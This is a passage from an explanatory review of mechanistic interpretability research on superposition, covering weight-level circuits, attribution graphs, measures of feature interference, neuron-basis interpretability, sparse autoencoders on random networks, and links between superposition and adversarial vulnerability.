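In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights helped on average, about 13% had no effect and about 40% were harmful. Removing 70% of the weights could still have little effect on performance because most helpful weights help only very slightly. The total benefit of the helpful weights in the sample was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones, so harmful weights in this model were common but individually weak. Keeping an estimated 2.4% of all weights would preserve 90% of the total benefit, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million weights.

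Turner and colleagues conclude that better scores for individual weights won't make the model readable. Helpfulness is the most direct measure, and it still leaves tens of millions of useful connections in a one-layer model. They suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong basis for describing the model. For example, if each of 100 tokens that end words makes each of 100 tokens that start words more likely, a token-by-token description needs 10,000 weights, all of them helpful. Treating the tokens as two groups reduces this to one connection and a list of each group's members.

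But they haven't found such a basis, and their result would also fit a model that really depends on millions of small effects. The transcoder also had several polysemantic features, and the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. In the toy model, longer training gave the interference weights more structure, so the proportions might change in a fully trained network.

Another approach is to train the model itself so that most of its weights are zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the circuits responsible for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary models with the same loss. But sparser weights make a model less capable, and Turner and colleagues cite a replication in which the small circuits did not always reflect how the model computed its answers.

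### Following one prompt at a time

Attribution graphs avoid most interference weights by describing what a model does on a single prompt. Olah and colleagues say this was the main reason for developing them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graphs with cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers.

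They first run the model on the prompt. Then they hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine where each position gets information from, and the factors that rescale the activations. They also add back whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so the output matches the original model's exactly. Each feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

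Aₛₜ = aₛwₛₜ

where aₛ is the activity of s on this prompt and wₛₜ is the virtual weight. If s is inactive, its contribution is zero, however large the weight. In the largest dictionary for an 18-layer test model, only about 88 of 10 million features were active on a typical token, so almost all virtual weights dropped out. Finally, Ameisen and colleagues remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

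Interference between features that are active on the same prompt stays in the graph, as it should, because it affects the output. The main drawback is that a graph for one prompt doesn't show which connections matter on other prompts. It also doesn't show why attention moved information from one position to another.

To get a more general picture, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight by the average activity of its source when its target is active. This removed many unrelated connections and made some features easier to understand. But it gave high scores to some extremely small weights and worked poorly for connections that suppress a feature. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the text used to measure how often features are active together, so they no longer describe the weights alone.

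## How noisy are overlapping representations in practice?

In the one-layer transformer described above, harmful connections were common but individually weak. Researchers disagree about how far this applies to larger networks. Some question whether overlap between features does any harm, and others question whether trained networks contain much overlap. It is also unclear how much overlap changes what networks do.

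### Is interference noise?

In the basic 2022 toy model, the features were independent, so a leak from one feature carried no information about whether another was present. Words in real text are correlated. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than average to contain "Christmas", so a leak from the "December" feature into the "Christmas" feature could make the "Christmas" reading more accurate.

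Suppose two on-or-off features share one dimension. If they point in opposite directions with length 1, the 2022 network (without biases) reproduces either feature perfectly when it is active alone. When both are active, they cancel, so both outputs are 0 and the squared errors add up to 2. If the features instead point in the same direction with length 0.71, every entry of WᵀW is 0.5. When both are active, each output receives 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from the other, for the correct total of 1. When only one is active, both outputs are 0.5 and the squared errors add up to 0.5.

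The same-direction arrangement therefore has the lower average error if the features occur together on more than a fifth of the inputs that contain either. It also needs half the total squared weight, so weight decay favours it. But when only one of the features is active, the network can't identify which one. With larger groups of related features, the network can avoid this problem by using directions that are similar but not identical.

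*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) found both arrangements in a network trained on real word statistics. The network had the 2022 architecture and was trained to compress and rebuild lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text. The months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words near the months they occur with. "December" raised the output for "Christmas", while the contributions of all twelve months nearly cancelled when added together.

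Words connected with the Beatles depended even more on context. The network could hardly reproduce them when they were the only active words, but it reproduced them fairly well in real passages. In 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the network's output for "Beatles". When similar passages didn't contain the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

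Helpful overlap didn't remove the need for filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear read-off could recover the 522 most frequent words to the standard that Prieto and colleagues set, but another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear read-off. Tighter compression and weight decay both made related words cluster more. Overlap that helps reconstruction may not help a researcher who wants to know what is in the input, because part of the reading for "Beatles" is inferred from the surrounding words.

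Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, draw a related distinction based on why features overlap. Interference is incidental if unrelated features share dimensions to save space, as in their example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which rarely appear in the same text. They call interference structural when the overlap reflects a real relationship, such as the order of the days of the week. An SAE that lists seven separate directions for the days loses that order. But structural overlap can still cause errors, because a leak from "Monday" to "Tuesday" is a mistake if the network's task depends on which day it is.

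Incidental overlap, meanwhile, may do very little, because features that are never active together can't interfere on any input. Angles alone therefore give a poor measure of interference. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, propose multiplying three quantities for each pair of SAE entries:

Iᵢⱼ = ρᵢⱼ πᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ

Here ρᵢⱼ is the dot product of the two directions, πᵢⱼ is the share of inputs on which both entries are active, and Mᵢⱼ is the average product of their strengths on those inputs. If the strengths are equal, a pair that overlaps by 0.05 and is active together on one input in 100 has a hundred times as much effective interference as a pair that overlaps by 0.5 but is active together on one input in 100,000.

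Costa and Tolooshams trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model. During training, overlap across the whole dictionary rose, while effective interference fell from an early peak. This fits their theoretical argument that training mainly pushes apart entries that are active together and does little to separate the others.

The remaining effect was large. In SAEs with separate reading vectors and directions, the interactions between entries amounted to about 40–50% of the average squared length of the reconstructions when their signs were ignored. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, leaving a net 15–25%. But little of this overlap disturbed the readings, because each reading vector was nearly at right angles to the directions of the entries that were most often and most strongly active alongside its own entry.

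These figures describe the SAE's entries, which may not be the network's features. If an SAE splits one feature into two similar entries, their interaction counts as interference. Costa and Tolooshams also call any positive interaction constructive, whether or not it makes the reconstruction more accurate, whereas Prieto and colleagues use "constructive" to mean helpful. Because the measure is an average, rare large interference can get the same score as frequent small interference. That difference matters for computation because a single large error can switch on the wrong neuron.

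### How much superposition is there?

Much of the case for superposition in language models began with neurons that researchers could not interpret. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they gave up on interpreting neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs. They estimated each neuron's effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average activations. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Circuits built from SAE features were no sparser than these neuron circuits.

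Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage because they used the output of the MLP, where a matrix has already mixed the neurons' activations. Circuits found in that output were about 100 times larger. A better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Still, a small circuit for one task doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one function.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons have one main job. Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate half-neuron. In preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These figures depend on the threshold below which activations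 are ignored and on what counts as one job. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

Cammarata also reinterprets InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that first made superposition seem plausible. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons in the next layer, and they interpreted this as a way of storing the car feature. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of dog neurons. After changes to the architecture that kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated concepts.

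That last result conflicts with the 2022 picture, in which a network short of space packs unrelated features together. Networks in the basic toy model could not merge features the way Cammarata describes, because the features were independent and there were no broader concepts to merge them into.

Two later studies looked at what neurons do to the rest of the model:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. (This model activates only some groups of its neurons, called experts, on each token, and the percentage refers to those.) Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".
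- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel, which looks polysemantic until one sees that it adds the token "John" in both cases.

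Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review* on reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Hilton's figure could be right even if individual neurons are readable, because someone could know what each neuron does without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine.

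inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, keeping as many neurons as it took to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed was about twenty times higher in the largest model than in the smallest.

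All those neurons write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 MLPs, or 458,752 in total, but its stream has only 4,096 dimensions. Even if each neuron had only one function, their writing directions would have to overlap. The largest Gemma 3 model has twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, but its stream is only about eight times as wide, so it has more neurons per dimension.

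Dimensions are also scarce at the output. Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that Llama 3 8B has to choose among more than 128,000 tokens using those 4,096 dimensions. Finding clean neurons in the MLPs therefore doesn't rule out superposition in the residual stream between them. However, the number of neurons or tokens isn't the number of independent features. Many neurons may write similar information to the stream, and "dog" and "dogs" can share most of a direction because their meanings are related. The much larger circuits that Arora and colleagues found in MLP outputs don't prove that features overlap either, because features can look mixed without overlapping, as in the counterexample of Shi and colleagues.

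### What a successful sparse autoencoder proves

To count the features in a layer, researchers usually need an SAE. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, take each SAE entry's share pᵢ of the total activity and compute

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is 1,000 if 1,000 entries are equally active, and much lower if a few of them account for most of the activity. Dividing F by the number of dimensions in the layer gives a measure of superposition, and values above 1 mean that features have to overlap. In toy models with known features, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition.

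The measure never went above 1 in small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, and their performance collapsed when Bereska and colleagues compressed them further. In these tasks most features are active on most inputs, so superposition would be expected to fail. The measure reached about 20 in an early MLP layer of the language model Pythia-70M, with some 10,000 effective features, although the paper also gives 5,600 for the same layer. Bereska and colleagues advise using the measure to compare networks, not as an absolute count, because it changes with the size of the SAE.

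A more basic problem is that SAEs also seem to work on untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score an SAE, they had a language model describe each dictionary entry from examples of text that activated it, then tested whether the description could be used to identify other tokens that activated the entry. The scores for trained and random networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well.

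The method doesn't find patterns in everything. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared, and the scores dropped to about chance. A random network, by contrast, still gives each token a consistent vector. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, many more than its activations have dimensions, so these random vectors overlap. An SAE that separates them may correctly represent the activations as having more sparse features than dimensions, even though the network learned none of those features. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that random networks preserve superposition already present in the input, but they also consider it possible that random networks create some of their own.

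One measure did distinguish trained networks from random ones. In trained models, SAE entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of abstract features, while most entries in random models kept responding to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues' interpretability scores also separated trained from random one-layer models, and SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. A good SAE score is therefore evidence that the activations have sparse structure, but researchers also need to compare against a random network to show that training produced this structure.

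### Does interference change what networks do?

On ordinary inputs, sparsity keeps most overlapping features from being active together. But an attacker can choose inputs that activate them in combinations that, as Stevinson and colleagues note, natural data never produces. This would help explain adversarial examples.

The idea that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks goes back to the 2022 toy model, where Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. There is a geometric reason to expect this. If n directions of length one are spread evenly over d dimensions, the squares of one feature's overlaps, including its overlap of 1 with itself, add up to n/d. For five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions, the sum is 5/2. An attacker can spread a small change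 across all the features in proportion to their overlap with a target feature. Before the bias and ReLU are applied, this moves the target's reading √(n/d) times as far as a change of the same total size to the target alone. With ten features per dimension, that is about three times as far.

Biases are a weak defence against attacks that exploit interference. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a bias can remove interference only while the total stays below some limit, and an attacker can make many small amounts of interference add up to exceed it. Any false activations then become inputs to the next layer, where the attacker can exploit further overlaps.

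Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend their result to real networks because other theories explain adversarial examples without superposition. According to one influential account from 2019, networks rely on "non-robust" features, patterns that predict the right answer on normal data but are easily disrupted by small changes. A network could be vulnerable in this way even if all its features were at right angles.

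If superposition does cause vulnerability, adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked examples, should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026) tested this in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, using a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Thirty features were strong, representing robust features, and 70 were weak, representing non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop all 70 weak features and keep the 30 strong ones at all four sparsity levels tested. A normally trained network kept all 100 features at the two highest sparsity levels.

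This links the two explanations, because a network that drops its fragile features also has fewer features to pack together. But the test was easy to pass because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. Losing a strong feature added about 900 times as much squared error, so almost any pressure to drop features would have removed the weak ones first. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range where adversarial training was already known to make the network drop more features. The paper's evidence that the dropped features had more interference is harder to interpret, because its formula, as printed, compares the 20 dimensions with one another rather than the 100 features.

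The prediction often failed in image classifiers. Bereska and colleagues used their measure to compare networks with different amounts of adversarial training. When the task had ten classes, the number of effective features fell by up to 60%. When it had only two, the number rose by up to 100%, even though the networks became more robust. The effect also depended on network size, since among single-layer networks trained on handwritten digits, those with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds features that help resist attacks if the network has spare capacity, and otherwise reduces the number of features.

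Elimadi's toy model had little room for its features, with five for every dimension, so its result is compatible with that of Bereska and colleagues. The results from the image classifiers contradict the simple claim that more superposition makes a network more vulnerable. A count of features doesn't include the angles between them or how often they are active together, so a network could gain features during adversarial training and still end up with fewer overlaps that an attacker can use. Bereska and colleagues didn't measure those overlaps.
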